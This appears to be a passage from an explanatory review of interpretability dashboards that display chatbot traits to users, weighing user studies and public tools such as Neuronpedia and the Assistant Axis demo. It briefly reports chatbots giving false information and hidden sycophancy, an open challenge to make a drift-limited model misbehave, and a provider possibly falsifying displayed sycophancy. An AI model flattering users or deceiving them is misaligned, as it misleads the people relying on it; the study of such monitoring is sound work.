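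The evidence that seeing the chart raised people's trust in their chatbot is weak. After the chat, the chart group reported higher average trust than the other group, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 (Cohen's d = 0.46, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). But the chart group had also started with slightly higher trust, and the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in final trust was only just significant (p = 0.042) and was one of ten questionnaire comparisons. Higher trust would not necessarily be good either, since unfaithful written explanations can also increase people's trust.

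The chart did not measurably change what people did. People with and without it tried about 1.6 prompts on average, ended up with chatbots that scored similarly on every trait, and were equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Those who saw the chart still rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. In the MIT Media Lab interview *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn concludes that "transparency alone is not enough".

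At its best, the chart could warn users of a problem in advance. One participant asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot would not prioritise these, and the chatbot then gave false information. Most participants had less reason to act on a warning, because an emotional support chatbot is easy to describe and they were already satisfied with theirs.

### A display that follows the conversation

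A chart based on the system prompt cannot show how a chatbot changes during a conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) addressed this in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* with a sunburst chart that updates after every message. A second panel traces one trait over the conversation, and a notice under the user's message names the trait that has just changed most. This version uses a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, and six traits, each paired with its opposite: empathy, toxicity, romance, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness.

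In the first session, all 246 participants had a list of trait definitions but no display. In the second, 81 again had only the list, 85 saw a static sunburst based on the system prompt, and 80 saw the updating version. In each session they read the chatbot's system prompt, rated the six traits, chatted for ten minutes and rated the traits again. One session used an ordinary assistant and the other a bolder chatbot that was willing to role-play.

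The outcome was the root mean squared error between a person's six ratings and the chatbot's scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1:

error = √(sum of (rating − score)² / 6)

Someone who is off by 0.5 on every trait has an error of 0.5, while someone who is off by 1 on a single trait and exactly right on the rest has an error of 0.41.

The main comparison was between the ratings after the chat and the average score over the conversation. The researchers also compared the ratings with the scores at the start and end. The table gives the effects as d, where negative values mean lower error.

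| Ratings and the scores they were compared with | Either display, compared with none | Updating display, compared with static |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, starting scores | −0.49 | not reported |
| After the chat, starting scores | −0.34 | not significant |
| After the chat, final scores | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat, average scores | −0.36 | −0.32 |

These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means a randomly chosen person with a display has a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time. The displays helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores were harder to predict.

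The displays may also have kept people from becoming overconfident. People without one rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, although they had not become more accurate. That increase was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the groups with a display showed no significant increase. However, this does not establish that the groups differed from each other.

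### Whether lower error means better foresight

Karny and colleagues interpret the lower error as a better understanding of the chatbot's behaviour. But they mark people's answers against the same numbers that the display shows. Suppose the updating display gives empathy scores of 0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.4 over four messages. A participant who watches only the display and answers −0.3, the average, has no error for that trait. Someone who reads every reply, finds the chatbot kind and answers 0.8 is off by 1.1.

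The largest effect in the table comes from the ratings before the chat, when people with a display could copy their answers from it. The researchers treat this comparison mainly as a check that people understood the chart. They argue that copying cannot explain the main result, because participants had to judge the whole conversation and no single reading contained the answer. The final scores give this some support, since the updating display should have had a clear advantage if people had simply copied the last reading, and it did not. But people who rated the conversation from a rough memory of the readings would still be getting their answers from the display. People with the updating display also reported relying on it more for their ratings than people with the static one did.

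One participant, P229, watched how the percentages moved with each new question and ended up among the most accurate tenth of those with the updating display. Another, P224, saw the same kind of display but preferred to judge the replies directly. P224 found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. That rating counted as a very large error because the model's empathy score was negative on every turn, averaging −0.38, although the researchers say the replies read as supportive on the surface. P224 may have missed a hidden coldness in the model, or the score may have been wrong, perhaps because its zero point was misplaced.

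A third participant, P146, saw only the static chart, which showed the chatbot as mildly empathetic. Judging by its replies, P146 found the chatbot robotic and uncaring. This matched the running score, which P146 could not see and which had dropped to about −0.5.

The results from the first session, when nobody had a display, raise the same question. People's error rose from 0.57 when they had only read the assistant's system prompt to 0.64 after ten minutes with the assistant. Karny and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's text is a poor guide to its internal state. But if the scores are meant to predict behaviour, people's ratings should have moved closer to the scores after they saw that behaviour.

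The case for the error measure therefore depends on whether the scores predict what the chatbot does. To validate the scores, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts per trait, ten for each level from 1 to 10. R² between the requested level and the chatbot's score was at least 0.90 for all six traits, clearly higher than in the first study. Three people, one of them an author of the paper, also judged the levels of 60 of the prompts and were off by about one point on average.

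This is good evidence that the scores reflect how strongly a prompt asks for a trait. But the human raters read the prompts, not the chatbot's replies, so they could not confirm that the chatbot behaved as instructed. R² would also be just as high if zero were in the wrong place, because the fitted line can have any intercept.

In another check, closer to real use, the researchers simulated conversations that included some messages meant to draw out a particular trait, and measured how much the score changed.

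| Trait and its opposite | Change with the assistant | Change with the role-playing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic, unempathetic | +0.66, −0.12 | +0.69, −0.06 |
| Robotic, human-like | +0.46, −0.45 | +0.60, −0.40 |
| Toxic, respectful | +0.24, −0.28 | +0.26, −0.27 |
| Sycophantic, honest | +0.06, −0.23 | +0.14, −0.14 |

All these changes are in the right direction, but messages designed to make the assistant sycophantic raised its score by only 0.06 on a scale spanning 2 units. The messages may not have made the assistant more sycophantic, or they may have done so with little effect on the score. Nobody rated the replies, so the results do not show which happened. The weak result matters because sycophancy is the researchers' example of a trait that can influence a chatbot's answer without showing in the text.

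A stronger test would use something other than the score as the correct answer. For example, participants could predict whether the chatbot will agree with a false statement in its next reply, and the researchers could check the reply. People who had never seen the scores could also rate the transcripts. If the display improved participants' predictions, or brought their judgments closer to those ratings, it would be helping them understand the chatbot.

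### Public demonstrations and a commercial panel

The public has had some chances to try such tools outside experiments. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. For 24 hours, anyone could talk to the resulting chatbot, which Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that changing one feature can affect nearly every answer, but users could not choose the feature or adjust its strength.

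Neuronpedia, an open-source website, lets visitors search more than 50 million features and other directions from openly available models, see the text that activates them, and steer a model with them while chatting. Visitors can also compare written labels with examples, which few other tools allow. The amount of material suits researchers better than someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is flattering them.

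One demonstration on the site is closer to the dashboard proposal. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes a direction that indicates how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. To find it, the researchers first recorded the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Visitors can watch the reading while they chat with two versions of a Llama model, one running normally and one with a limit on how far its activations can drift from the assistant role. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, invite people to try to make the limited version misbehave, and say it can be done. Visitors can compare the reading with what each version writes, which teaches them more about what the reading means than its label would.

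Companies have begun to offer similar displays. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an early preview release that combined a chat window with features from a small Llama model. The concepts panel in Guide Labs' Clarity describes the chatbot's text, not its user. In Plant and Guo's example, a question about African fauna brings up "Wildlife". The user then searches for "marine", amplifies "Marine Sea Life", and compares the old and new answers side by side.

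Plant and Guo also ask Clarity to describe a computer scientist and get a very male answer. They suppress a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the new description is gender-neutral. They say this gives more confidence in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. One neutral description is weak evidence for that, because a model can avoid gendered words and still rank a woman's application lower. To test for this, someone would have to change the applicant's gender and see whether the recommendation changes, as Huang and colleagues' example of a screening model shows.

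In *Dashboards for AI* (2025), Viégas and Wattenberg returned to their proposal and suggested that common measurements could lead to standards, as speedometers go with speed limits. Pataranutaporn similarly compares future displays to nutrition labels. Both comparisons assume that somebody checks that the displayed information is accurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot's provider could quietly lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer. Users who see only the display could not detect this, though an outside inspector with access to the activations could.
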